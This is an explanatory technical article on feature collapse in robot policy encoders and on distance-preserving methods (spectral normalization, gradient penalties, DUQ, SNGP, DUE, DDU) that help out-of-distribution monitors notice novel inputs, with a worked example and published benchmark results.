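# Feature collapse and distance awareness in robot policy encoders

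## What feature collapse is and why it hides novelty from density scores

Feature collapse is a failure in which a neural network gives an input unlike its training data the same internal representation as a familiar input. A safety monitor that uses this representation to judge whether an input is unfamiliar cannot tell the two apart, because no calculation can separate identical representations. Researchers named the problem in 2020, in work on image classifiers. It now matters in robotics too, because engineers attach such monitors to robots that learn their behaviour from examples.

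A robot policy is a program that chooses a robot's actions based on its observations. A learned policy usually has two parts. The policy encoder turns observations, such as camera images, into a vector of numbers called features, and the action head turns these features into actions, such as a short sequence of gripper movements. Behaviour cloning trains both parts on expert demonstrations to reproduce the expert's actions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that starts from a network already trained on images and text and is then trained to output actions.

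Such policies often fail when the scene changes. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, had a two-armed robot clean up a spill with a towel. The towels in its demonstrations were all white or grey, and the robot typically failed when given a green one. A monitor that reads the policy's features can warn an operator only if the green towel changes those features.

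### Density scores

A density score is a number saying how far an input's features lie from the features of the training data. A common choice is the squared Mahalanobis distance. The engineer runs the training data through the encoder and computes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the resulting features. A new input with features $z$ then gets the score

$$D^2(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu).$$

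With a single feature, this is the squared number of standard deviations between $z$ and the mean. With several, the formula accounts for how much the training features vary in each direction, so a one-unit step adds much more to the score in a direction where they hardly vary than in one where they vary widely. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, which the engineer sets so that only a small share of familiar inputs, say 5%, would exceed it.

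Roboticists already use such scores. *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025) tracked the Mahalanobis distance during a scooping task. For the weakest policy, the distance peaked at about 160 about 25 seconds into the run, when the spoon moved outside the target bowl and the robot got stuck. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) measured distances inside a fine-tuned VLA, in the encoder for the robot's joint configuration, and set its alarm thresholds from the distances among training examples.

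Density scores rely on unfamiliar inputs getting unfamiliar features, but ordinary training does not ensure this. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that an unconstrained network can map two inputs to any two points in feature space, regardless of the distance between the inputs.

### Where collapse comes from

The term "feature collapse" comes from van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. It means that a network maps inputs unlike the training data to features that training inputs also occupy. They built an image classifier that keeps one reference point per class in feature space and measures uncertainty as the distance to the nearest one. Training pulled each training image towards the reference point of its own class but did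 not determine where other kinds of image would go. Some could land close to a reference point, and the classifier would then assign them high confidence. The software library for uncertainty estimation described in *probly* (2026) includes their method.

Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, attributes the collapse to training, because a model that never had to map the new inputs differently may not learn to do so. In behaviour cloning, the loss compares the policy's actions with the expert's actions on the demonstrated inputs. If some aspect of the scene never affected the expert's action, an encoder that drops it can achieve as low a loss as one that keeps it.

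Some training objectives reward collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studies networks that feed their features into a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Their training objective includes a penalty that shrinks as the features of the training examples bunch together along a line, so training squeezes the feature space. A plain behaviour-cloning loss has no such term, so it allows collapse without rewarding it.

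The same work shows how much collapse can damage a novelty score. The networks learned to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and then had to distinguish these from photographs of house numbers. One method, on an ordinary network, scored 0.498 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The network still classified 93.6% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, so its accuracy did not reveal the problem. A second method on the same type of network scored 0.876, which suggests that collapse comes in degrees. Both methods scored about 0.96 with a network constrained to preserve distances, but that network also had a different architecture, so the constraint may not explain the whole gain.

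In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained several networks on handwritten digits, then compared their density scores for digits and pictures of clothing. The scores overlapped in two older architectures without constraints but separated in a newer one with spectral normalization, which caps how far each layer can stretch distances.

### A worked example

Suppose an observation consists of $x_1$, the distance from the gripper to its target, and $x_2$, some other fact about the scene. Across the demonstrations, $x_1$ follows a standard normal distribution and $x_2$ is always 0. The expert moves by $x_1$.

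One encoder, $f$, outputs only $x_1$, and its action head returns that number as the action. Another encoder, $g$, outputs the pair $(x_1, x_2/2)$, and its action head returns only the first entry. Both policies reproduce every demonstration perfectly, and testing them on more demonstrations from the same source would not reveal any difference.

The demonstrations do not determine how much the policy's action depends on $x_2$. Suppose the action is $x_1 + w x_2$, where $w is a weight that training can adjust. The average squared error is $w^2$ times the average of $x_2^2$. Since $x_2$ is always 0 in the demonstrations, the error is 0 for every $w$. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, would then shrink $w$ towards 0. If $x_2$ did vary in the demonstrations without affecting the expert's action, reducing the error would also push $w$ to 0. In either case, the encoder can still keep $x_2$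 in a separate feature that the action head does not use, as $g$ does. This shows that collapse can happen, but only measurements on trained policies can show how often it does.

Now the robot meets the input (0.5, 8). No demonstration came anywhere near it.

Its feature under $f$ is 0.5. The training features have mean 0 and variance 1, so its squared distance from the mean is 0.25. The monitor's threshold is 3.84, which 95% of familiar inputs stay below, so the monitor does not flag the input. About 62% of familiar inputs score higher than this one.

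Under $g$ the features are (0.5, 4). The second feature never varied in training, so its variance is 0 and the covariance matrix has no inverse. The usual fix is to add a small constant to each variance, here 0.01. The score becomes $0.5^2/1.01 + 4^2/0.01$, or about 1,600.

| Encoder | Features of (0.5, 8) | Squared distance | 95% threshold | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f = x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.84 | no |
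| $g = (x_1, x_2/2)$ | (0.5, 4) | about 1,600 | about 3.80 | yes |

The size of that second score depends heavily on the choice of 0.01. Adding 1 instead would lower the score to about 16 and give a threshold of 1.92, so the alarm would still sound. No such adjustment helps with $f$, because it maps 8 and 0 to the same feature.

Whether the missing alarm under $f$ is a fault depends on what $x_2$ represents. If $x_2$ is the colour of the table, the right action is still 0.5 and the policy takes it, so the monitor is right not to raise an alarm. An alarm from $g$ would stop a robot that was about to succeed. Colour is then a nuisance variation, a change in the input that should not change the correct action. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* treats this kind of compression as an advantage, on the grounds that distances in a trained encoder then reflect what matters for control.

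Suppose $x_2$ instead measures how far an obstacle sticks out into the gripper's path. The expert would have steered around it, but no demonstration contained an obstacle, so the recorded actions don't show this. The policy moves by 0.5 and hits the obstacle, even though the input's novelty score is lower than that of most training inputs. The demonstrations, the loss and the two encoders are the same under both interpretations of $x_2$, so the knowledge that obstacles matter and table colours do not has to come from outside the data.

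The example is based on one in the 2020 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues. In that version, the label depends on the sign of $x_1$, apart from occasional noise, and the test input is (1, 1000). Such an abnormal value of $x_2$ deserves attention if it is a medical measurement, but the model is right to ignore it if it is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet.

### Why calibration cannot repair the score

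The threshold of 3.84 came from the known shape of the normal distribution. Real features seldom have a known shape, and engineers often take the threshold from data by a method called conformal prediction. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) sets out the recipe for detecting outliers. The engineer picks a tolerable rate of false alarms $\alpha$, computes the scores of $n$ familiar examples that played no part in building the score, and sorts them from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position

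$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

A new familiar input then raises an alarm with probability at most $\alpha$, whatever distribution the scores follow. For $\alpha = 0.05$, a finite threshold requires at least 19 examples. With fewer, the position is past the end of the list, and only an infinite threshold guarantees this bound.

In robotics, each calibration example is usually a whole run of the task. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) takes the highest score from each calibration run and sets the threshold at the 0.9 quantile of those scores. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) also calibrates on successful runs, to bound the chance that a new successful run triggers a false alarm at any point. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) proves a bound of this type for a monitor that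 checks whether a policy's planned actions stay consistent over time. He also states that the monitor has no formal guarantee of detecting failures, which would require calibration data from failed runs.

The guarantee covers only familiar inputs, so feature collapse can still hide novel ones. In the worked example, if $x_1$ still follows the standard normal distribution across a set of novel inputs, their scores under $f$ have exactly the same distribution as the familiar scores, whatever the values of $x_2$. A threshold with a 5% false alarm rate therefore catches 5% of these novel inputs, and one with a 20% rate catches 20%. To flag the input (0.5, 8), the engineer would have to lower the threshold below 0.25, which would also flag about 62% of familiar inputs.

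Statisticians express the same limit through p-values. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, rank a new input's score among the calibration scores, and the rank gives the probability that a familiar input would look at least as strange. For (0.5, 8) under $f$, that probability is about 0.62, which is no evidence of novelty. The p-value is valid, but its power to detect outliers depends on the score, which here contains no information about $x_2$. Bates and colleagues add that the false-alarm guarantee for familiar inputs holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an engineer with an unlucky set may see a false-alarm rate above $\alpha$.

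In *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a calibrated score failed in this way. They studied a dynamics model, which predicts the next internal state from the current one and a steering command, so the result applies to policy encoders only by analogy. They trained the model on collision-free drives around an obstacle. Near the obstacle, the drives contained only safe steering, with little variety, and the model learned to respond too weakly to the steering command. As Yu and colleagues progressively altered the commands, the model's predictions fell further short of the true change but still resembled states from the training data. On average, a score based on distance to the nearest training examples stayed below its calibrated threshold over the whole range of alterations.

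They also derived a condition for the failure. Suppose the true next state moves by at least $m$ for each unit of change in the command, while the predicted state moves by at most $L$, with $L$ smaller than $m$. The prediction error is then at least $m - L$ times the change in the command, minus the initial error. The score rises by at most $L$ times its sensitivity to the prediction for each unit of change in the command. If the score starts far enough below the threshold, some range of commands produces a large error without triggering the alarm. Recalibrating on familiar drives does not change the gap between $m$ and $L$.

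Calibrated thresholds can also raise too many false alarms once conditions change. Xu and colleagues set thresholds from familiar runs only, then changed the starting conditions on their real robot. Most of the scores they tested did worse, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. The bound on false alarms did not cover the changed conditions, so these results do not contradict it.

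### The bi-Lipschitz inequality

If the trouble is that far-apart inputs can share features, one response is to forbid it in the definition of the encoder. Write $h$ for the encoder, $d_I$ for a distance between inputs and $d_F$ for a distance between features. The encoder is bi-Lipschitz if there are two positive constants $K_L$ and $K_U$ such that, for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$K_L\, d_I(x,x') \;\le\; d_F(h(x),h(x')) \;\le\; K_U\, d_I(x,x').$$

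The left side prevents collapse by requiring the features of two distant inputs to be at least $K_L$ times as far apart as the inputs themselves. The right side prevents a tiny change in the input, such as sensor noise, from causing a large change in the features. Mukhoti and colleagues call the left side sensitivity and the right side smoothness, and note that an encoder without smoothness may generalize poorly to new inputs.

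The right side alone does not prevent feature collapse because, as van Amersfoort and colleagues observed in 2020, an encoder that outputs the same constant for every input satisfies it. In a two-dimensional test problem, their uncertainty estimates were much worse when they penalized only excessive sensitivity than when they also penalized insufficient sensitivity.

In the worked example, $g$ satisfies the inequality with $K_L = 1/2$ and $K_U = 1$, because it keeps $x_1$ unchanged and halves $x_2$. Encoder $f$ satisfies the upper bound but violates the lower one, because (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 8) are 8 apart as inputs but have identical features. An encoder that divided $x_2$ by a million would satisfy both bounds, but with $K_L$ at one millionth, the novel input would again score about 0.25, even with the 0.01 adjustment. The inequality is useful to a monitor only if $K_L$ is large enough that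 a novel input's distance in feature space exceeds the ordinary spread of the features.

Camera images add two further difficulties. Smith and colleagues proved that no map to fewer dimensions than its input can be bi-Lipschitz. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so an encoder that condenses it into a few hundred or a few thousand features must collapse some pairs of distant images. Engineers can hope to control only which pairs collapse. The second difficulty is defining the input distance $d_I$. Valentin argues that it ought to capture differences in meaning, and that nobody has an easy way to define such a distance. Measured pixel by pixel, a new table colour changes an image much more than a thin obstacle does, so an encoder that preserved pixel distances would give far more weight to the harmless colour change.

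### Other phenomena with similar names

Neural collapse is the tendency of a classifier's training features to cluster tightly around one mean per class late in training. Feature collapse occurs when an encoder maps novel inputs among the training features, and either can occur without the other. Training features can form tight clusters while a novel input lands in the empty space between them, where a density score easily detects it. A novel input can also land among training features that are widely spread. Robot actions are mostly continuous and have no classes, so the definition of neural collapse needs some adapting for policies.

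"Feature collapse" can also mean a loss of feature dimensions, in which the training features vary along only a few directions. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the term this way in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, where they report the effect in classifiers trained with a particular loss function. The shared name can mislead, because losing dimensions doesn't necessarily hide novelty. In the worked example, encoder $g$ has lost a dimension, since its second feature is constant across the training data, but it easily detects the novel input, which encoder $f$ misses despite making full use of its single dimension. Ding and colleagues also apply the term to novel images whose features gather near the origin of the feature space. Those images remain detectable if the training features lie elsewhere.

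Fine-tuning can also erase what a network learned earlier. A VLA may start out able to recognize thousands of objects and lose part of that ability while it trains on robot demonstrations. Detecting this loss requires comparing the same network before and after fine-tuning, whereas feature collapse is a property of the finished encoder and its inputs. The loss can cause feature collapse if the lost ability kept obstacles distinct from bare tables. But a policy trained from scratch on the demonstrations can also collapse the two.

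## The case for constraining the encoder to preserve distances

A density score can detect novel inputs only if the encoder maps them away from the training features. Ordinary training does not ensure this, so some researchers design the architecture to ensure it. They restrict the encoder to functions that preserve distances, so training cannot produce an encoder that maps distant inputs to nearby features.

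Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, support this view with a worst-case argument. They consider a classifier with $K$ classes and assume that the true labels of unfamiliar inputs could be anything at all. The predictions that minimize the worst possible error are then

$$p(y\mid x) = P(\text{familiar})\;p_{\text{learned}}(y\mid x) + P(\text{unfamiliar})\;\frac{1}{K}.$$

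The classifier should use what it has learned on familiar inputs and give every class the same probability on unfamiliar ones. To do so, it must estimate how likely an input is to be familiar, which Liu and colleagues say requires a measure of distance from the training data. An ordinary classifier's confidence depends instead on how far the input's features lie from the boundary between classes, so it can be very confident about a point far from all the training data.

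The argument depends on its worst-case assumption. Liu, Padhy and colleagues call the uniform prediction conservative in the journal version of the work, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022). It is reasonable for a classifier trained on trucks to favour "truck" when shown its first pickup truck. Similarly, it is often reasonable for a robot to carry on when the table is a new colour. The case for distance awareness is strongest when a wrong action could have serious consequences and nobody knows whether the learned behaviour will still work. For a robot, the equivalent of a uniform prediction would be to stop or ask for help.

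For distance awareness, Liu and colleagues require the score to rise with distance in feature space and the encoder to satisfy the bi-Lipschitz inequality, so that feature distances correspond to input distances. Density scores already meet the first requirement, so only the requirement on the encoder remains.

### The bound for residual layers

Many modern networks consist largely of residual layers. Such a layer adds a learned correction to its input instead of replacing it:

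$$f(x) = x + g(x).$$

ResNets, a common family of image networks, have this form, and so do transformers, the architecture behind most VLAs. The added $x$ is a shortcut that carries the input past the learned part.

Suppose $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $c$, with $c$ below 1. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$f(x)-f(x') = (x-x') + (g(x)-g(x')).$$

The second bracket is at most $c$ times as long as the first. If both point the same way, the total length is at most $1+c$ times the original distance. If they point in opposite directions, at least $1-c$ times the original distance remains. Therefore

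$$(1-c)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert \;\le\; (1+c)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

Each further layer multiplies these factors again, so $n$ layers scale distances by between $(1-c)^n$ and $(1+c)^n$.

| Cap $c$ on each correction | Smallest factor after ten layers | Largest factor after ten layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 |
| 0.9 | $10^{-10}$ | 613 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,024 |

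In the worked example, the inputs (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 8) are 8 apart. Ten layers with $c = 0.1$ keep their features at least 2.8 apart. With $c = 0.9$, the bound guarantees a gap of only $8 \times 10^{-10}$, which 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent between numbers near 1. The features would get that close only if every layer pushed this pair together as much as the cap allows. A trained network may preserve distances far better, but the bound gives no reason to expect it.

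A small cap limits what the network can learn. With $c = 0.1$, a layer can change the difference between two inputs by only a tenth of its length. Liu and colleagues warned in 2022 that too strict a cap pushes layers towards copying their input, which harms generalization. They also restricted the bound to networks whose features have as many dimensions as the input, since a map to fewer dimensions must collapse some pairs of inputs. They wrote that strict preservation is "both impossible and likely undesirable" in practice, and recommended approximate preservation with a looser cap. This weakens the case considerably, because only the strict version has a useful guarantee.

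### Spectral normalization

To cap $c$, engineers need to limit how much the learned part of each layer, $g$, can stretch distances. In the simplest case, $g(x) = \sigma(Wx+b)$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights, $b$ is a constant vector and $\sigma$ is an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Adding $b$ doesn't change the distance between two points, and ReLU never increases it. So $g$ can stretch distances by at most the largest singular value of $W$, which is the greatest factor by which $W$ can lengthen any vector. Spectral normalization keeps this value at or below a chosen cap.

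Calculating the largest singular value of $W$ exactly after every training update would be slow, so engineers estimate it by power iteration. They take a vector $v$ of length 1, multiply it by $W$ and then by the transpose of $W$, and rescale the result to length 1. Each round turns $v$ further towards the direction that $W$ stretches most, and the length of $Wv$ approaches the largest singular value. Suppose $W$ has singular values 3 and 1, and $v$ starts halfway between the two corresponding directions. The estimate is 2.24 at the start, 2.98 after one round and 2.9998 after two. Because weights change little from one update to the next, an engineer can keep $v$ between updates and run only one round per update, as Mukhoti and colleagues did.

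Call the estimate $\hat\lambda$. If it exceeds the cap $c$, the weights are too large, and the training program replaces $W$ with

$$\frac{c}{\hat\lambda}\,W.$$

Otherwise it leaves $W$ unchanged. With $c = 0.9$ and $\hat\lambda = 3$, the program multiplies $W$ by 0.3, and the singular values fall from 3 and 1 to 0.9 and 0.3. The procedure shrinks every direction and sets no minimum, so a network without shortcuts can still collapse inputs under spectral normalization. In a residual layer, only the shortcut protects against collapse, and the cap keeps $g$ from cancelling the shortcut.

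Most layers in real image encoders are convolutions, which slide a small filter across the image. Power iteration is exact for filters that cover a single pixel. For larger filters, van Amersfoort and colleagues used an approximation in 2021 that gives a lower bound on the exact value. If the estimate is too low, the program shrinks the weights too little, and the layer can stretch distances by more than the cap.

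Batch normalization is a greater problem. This common layer divides each channel of its input by the channel's standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned weight $\gamma$. It can stretch distances by up to

$$\max_i \left|\frac{\gamma_i}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_i}}\right|,$$

where $i$ runs over the channels. Liu and colleagues normalized only the convolutions in 2020. Van Amersfoort and colleagues then measured the batch-normalization layers of 15 image classifiers that they had trained without spectral normalization. The stretch factors reached about 12, and 95% of the factors for individual channels exceeded 1. A convolution capped at 0.9 and followed by a factor of 12 could stretch a distance by 10.8, far outside the range where the residual bound applies.

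Batch normalization can cancel the cap entirely. If spectral normalization shrinks a convolution's output to 30%, the output's standard deviation also shrinks to 30%, and batch normalization restores the original scale when it divides by that standard deviation. Van Amersfoort and colleagues therefore extended the cap to batch normalization by reducing $\gamma$ wherever the stretch was too large. This limits how much the whole network can stretch distances, but does not by itself limit how much it can shrink them.

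ResNets also reduce the resolution of the image at some layers, where the shortcut cannot copy its input unchanged. The usual shortcut keeps only the top-left pixel of each two-by-two block, so Mukhoti and colleagues replaced it with one that averages the four pixels. They also replaced ReLU with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. Both changes preserve more of the input, but different blocks can still have the same average. Van Amersfoort and colleagues list these reductions in resolution as the main limitation of their method.

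The caps used in practice are too loose for the proof. In 2021, van Amersfoort and colleagues chose $c = 3$, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy, and Mukhoti and colleagues also settled on 3. At that value the lower factor $1-c$ is negative, so the inequality holds even if the encoder collapses distances to zero. Their results are therefore evidence about a mild restraint on a network with shortcuts. The residual bound explains why such a restraint might help, but does not guarantee that it will.

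### The two-sided gradient penalty

An alternative is to leave the weights free and add a term to the training loss. van Amersfoort and colleagues did this in 2020 for their classifier with one reference point per class. Let $K_c(x)$ be the closeness of an image's features to the reference point of class $c$, which is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. The penalty is

$$\lambda\left(\Big\lVert \nabla_x \sum_c K_c(x)\Big\rVert^2 - 1\right)^2.$$

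The gradient $\nabla_x$ measures how strongly the summed closeness responds to small changes in each pixel. The penalty grows as this response moves away from 1 in either direction, and $\lambda$ sets its weight in the loss. A one-sided penalty applies only when the response exceeds 1, so it permits an encoder whose output doesn't change with its input.

The two-sided penalty also permits some collapse. Encoder $f$ in the worked example outputs $x_1$, so its gradient is (1, 0) everywhere and has length 1. A two-sided penalty on that output would be zero, even though $f$ discards $x_2$. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty has no effect on directions at right angles to the gradient, and they call their explanation of why it works "speculative". Each image in their main experiment contains 3,072 numbers, but the penalty constrains the response in only one direction at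 each training image.

The penalty is also slow to compute. One pass through the training data took 103 seconds with it and 27 seconds without it. Training an ensemble of five ordinary classifiers took 105 seconds, so the method was barely faster to train, though it remained about four times faster in use.

Liu and colleagues object that the penalty suits residual networks badly, because forcing the slope of $x + g(x)$ to be 1 can push $g$ towards 0 and leave a layer that only copies its input. This objection would apply most directly to a penalty on each layer. Van Amersfoort and colleagues penalized only the final output, and their ResNet still classified 93.2% of its test images correctly, compared with 94.2% without the penalty. But by 2021 they had switched to spectral normalization because they found it more stable.

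### Encoders that are bi-Lipschitz by construction

Some layers satisfy both sides of the inequality whatever training does within a fixed limit. One example is a reversible layer, which splits its input into two halves, $a$ and $b$, and outputs

$$(a,\; b + m(a)),$$

where $m$ is a learned function. Subtracting $m(a)$ from the second half recovers $b$, so two different inputs can never have the same output. If $m$ stretches distances by at most $L$, the layer stretches them by at most $1+L$. The same limit applies to its inverse, so the layer always keeps at least $1/(1+L)$ of every distance.

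Unlike the residual bound, the reversible layer's bound never reaches zero. With $L = 3$, a reversible layer keeps at least a quarter of every distance, while a residual layer with $c = 3$ has no guaranteed minimum. But the bounds multiply across layers, so ten such reversible layers are guaranteed to keep only about a millionth of the original distance.

Ordinary layers can also be bi-Lipschitz. If $W$ is a rotation, it preserves every distance exactly, and a leaky ReLU with a negative slope of 0.01 then keeps at least a hundredth of each distance. Ten such layers guarantee a factor of only $10^{-20}$. A bi-Lipschitz encoder is therefore fairly easy to build, but it is hard to make the lower constant large enough for a monitor to use.

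Reversible encoders also have practical drawbacks. Van Amersfoort and colleagues considered them in 2021 but chose spectral normalization because reversible networks use much more memory and can be difficult to train. A reversible encoder cannot discard dimensions, so a 224-by-224-pixel colour image would yield 150,528 features. The covariance matrix for a Mahalanobis score would then have about 22.7 billion entries and need about 90 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. An engineer would have to reduce the number of features before scoring them, which could cause the collapse that the encoder avoided.

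### Four methods

In 2020 and 2021, researchers combined these constraints with different scores to produce four methods. Each needs only one pass through one network, which matters for a robot that must act in real time. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary classifier took 3.9 milliseconds per image, their constrained classifier took 6.3, and an ensemble of ten networks took 38.

| Method | Constraint on the encoder | Source of the novelty score |
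|---|---|---|
| DUQ (Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification) | two-sided gradient penalty | distance to the nearest class reference point |
| SNGP (Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process) | shortcuts and spectral normalization | Gaussian process built from random features |
| DUE (Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation) | shortcuts and spectral normalization, including batch normalization | Gaussian process built from learned reference locations |
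| DDU (Deep Deterministic Uncertainty) | shortcuts and spectral normalization | probability density fitted after training |

DUQ (van Amersfoort et al., 2020) trains its encoder and its score together. During training, each reference point is a moving average of the features assigned to it. The method requires classes, so it does not extend to continuous outputs such as robot actions.

SNGP is the method of Liu and colleagues. It replaces the classifier's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. The layer multiplies the features by a fixed random matrix, adds a random offset and takes cosines, which gives a vector $\phi$ of 1,024 numbers. A linear layer then turns $\phi$ into class scores, and the variance of each score is

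$$\phi^\top \hat\Sigma\, \phi.$$

Each training example reduces this variance for inputs with a similar $\phi$, so it stays high where there were no examples.

This approximation can fail on very large datasets. Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed this in 2021 on a problem with one input and one output, by training SNGP on a thousand points and then on a million from the same source. In a region without training data, the uncertainty was wide after a thousand points, but after a million it was as narrow as in regions full of data. The 1,024 cosines can represent only a limited number of patterns, and with enough examples the uncertainty becomes small for all of them. A distance-preserving encoder would not fix this, because the error arises after the features are computed.

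Their own method, DUE, uses a different approximation that avoids the problem. It summarizes the training set with a few reference points in feature space and adjusts them during training. Ten were enough for the CIFAR-10 photographs. DUE also handles continuous outputs. In a test on medical records of about 750 infants, it predicted how much each child would benefit from a treatment and referred the 10% most uncertain cases to an expert. Its average error on the rest was 0.48, compared with 0.91 when it referred cases at random. An ensemble of five networks had an error of 0.76. The inputs were tables of measurements. The comparison did not include DUE without its constraint, so it does not show how much the constraint contributed.

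Of the four methods, DDU, from Mukhoti and colleagues, changes training the least. The engineer adds spectral normalization, makes the small changes to the shortcuts and activations, and trains the classifier as usual. The engineer then fits one normal distribution per class to the training features and scores a new input by its density under the mixture of these distributions. With a single normal distribution, this score would rank inputs exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does, so DDU is the closest of the four to the monitors that roboticists already attach to policies. An engineer could constrain a policy's encoder, train it by behaviour cloning and keep the same density score.

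### The two-moons demonstration

The best-known illustration of these methods uses points in a plane that form two interleaved crescents, the "two moons", one for each class. A good uncertainty estimate should be low on the crescents and high everywhere else.

Liu and colleagues trained networks with 12 layers of 128 units on this problem. An ensemble was uncertain only near the boundary between the classes and remained confident far from the data. Replacing the output layer with a Gaussian process did not fix this, because the unconstrained encoder could still discard information that did not help separate the crescents. Adding spectral normalization gave an uncertainty map close to that of an exact Gaussian process applied directly to the points.

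Mukhoti and colleagues obtained a similar result with a density score. Their four-layer network with shortcuts and spectral normalization assigned high confidence only to points on the crescents, while a fully connected network with neither feature produced a poor confidence map.

These demonstrations show the mechanism clearly, but in unusually favourable conditions. The networks mapped two-dimensional inputs to 128 dimensions, so they did not have to reduce the number of dimensions. Straight-line distance in the plane was also the distance that mattered, which is rarely true of pixel-wise distance between images.

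### Image classifiers with and without the constraint

Stronger evidence comes from image classifiers trained with and without the constraint on the same architecture. DUE has no such comparison, because its unconstrained version used a different architecture. In the table, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are sets of small photographs, with CIFAR-100 covering a hundred kinds of object. The scores for DUQ and DDU use the scale on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The SNGP scores measure the area under a precision-recall curve, where 1 is also perfect but the score for guessing depends on the mix of images, so they are not comparable with the other rows.

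| Method | Training images | Novel images | Without constraint | With constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 0.861 | 0.927 |
| DUQ | clothing | handwritten digits | 0.948 | 0.932 |
| SNGP | CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 0.976 | 0.990 |
| SNGP | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.887 | 0.905 |
| SNGP | CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 0.876 | 0.923 |
| SNGP | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.746 | 0.801 |
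| DDU | CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| DDU | CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| DDU | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.781 | 0.831 |

The constraint usually helped, raising the score by up to about 0.07. DUQ gained most on CIFAR-10, though without the constraint it had done worse than an ordinary classifier, which scored 0.906. On clothing and digits, the penalty weight of 0.5 used in both rows of the table lowered the score, but a weight of 0.05 raised it slightly, to 0.955. The right amount of sensitivity therefore varied with the dataset, and an engineer who does not know what novel inputs to expect cannot tune it directly. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suggested choosing the weight by how well the score identifies the classifier's own mistakes on familiar images.

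The SNGP results support the claim that the encoder and the score both matter. On CIFAR-100, spectral normalization with an ordinary output layer gave 0.879 for detecting house numbers, no better than the 0.882 of an unmodified classifier. A Gaussian process on an unconstrained encoder gave 0.876. Only the combination improved detection, to 0.923. In a language model that had to recognize requests outside the 150 services it knew, each change helped a little on its own, and the two together raised the separation score from 0.897 to 0.969.

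Other researchers found smaller gains from SNGP. In a 2021 test by van Amersfoort and colleagues, SNGP scored 0.940 at telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers and an ordinary network scored 0.932, a difference within the margin of error. Mukhoti and colleagues measured 0.940 for SNGP and 0.944 for the ordinary network on the same task, but found that SNGP was better at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, by 0.911 to 0.894. The two teams shared two members and were proposing rival methods, so their results are not fully independent checks.

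Mukhoti and colleagues tested which half of the constraint mattered more. They applied spectral normalization to VGG-16, a network without shortcuts. Its score for CIFAR-10 and house numbers rose only from 0.893 to 0.896, and its scores for the other pairs changed by even less or fell slightly. This fits the theory, since spectral normalization does nothing to prevent collapse in a network without shortcuts. Their residual network reached 0.961 without spectral normalization. They concluded that the shortcuts probably contribute more than spectral normalization does. The two architectures differ in other ways too, including accuracy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the shortcuts. Still, it suggests that a robot policy with a residual encoder may already have much of the available protection, and that adding spectral normalization could bring only a modest improvement.

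Results on larger, more varied photographs were much weaker. Mukhoti and colleagues trained classifiers on ImageNet, which covers a thousand kinds of object, and tested them on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs of other objects that classifiers tend to mislabel with confidence. DDU scored 0.594 with one residual network and 0.632 with a wider one, clearly better than ordinary confidence scores, which reached about 0.51 and 0.50. But a monitor with DDU's scores would still miss many novel images or raise many false alarms. These photographs are closer to a robot's camera view than the 32-by-32-pixel images of CIFAR-10, where most of the evidence comes from.

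### Later findings

Later work has found conditions where a constrained encoder is not enough. In *Meta Learning Low Rank Covariance Factors for Energy-Based Deterministic Uncertainty*, Willette, Lee and colleagues (2021) studied classifiers that must learn each new task from a few examples. They measured calibration error, the gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, on images from classes outside the task. In a test with five classes and five examples of each, the error was 47.1% for the basic method and 46.8% with spectral normalization. Versions modelled on DDU and SNGP had errors of 46.8% and 45.8%. A network that learned to predict each class's covariance from its few examples reduced the error to 32.2%.

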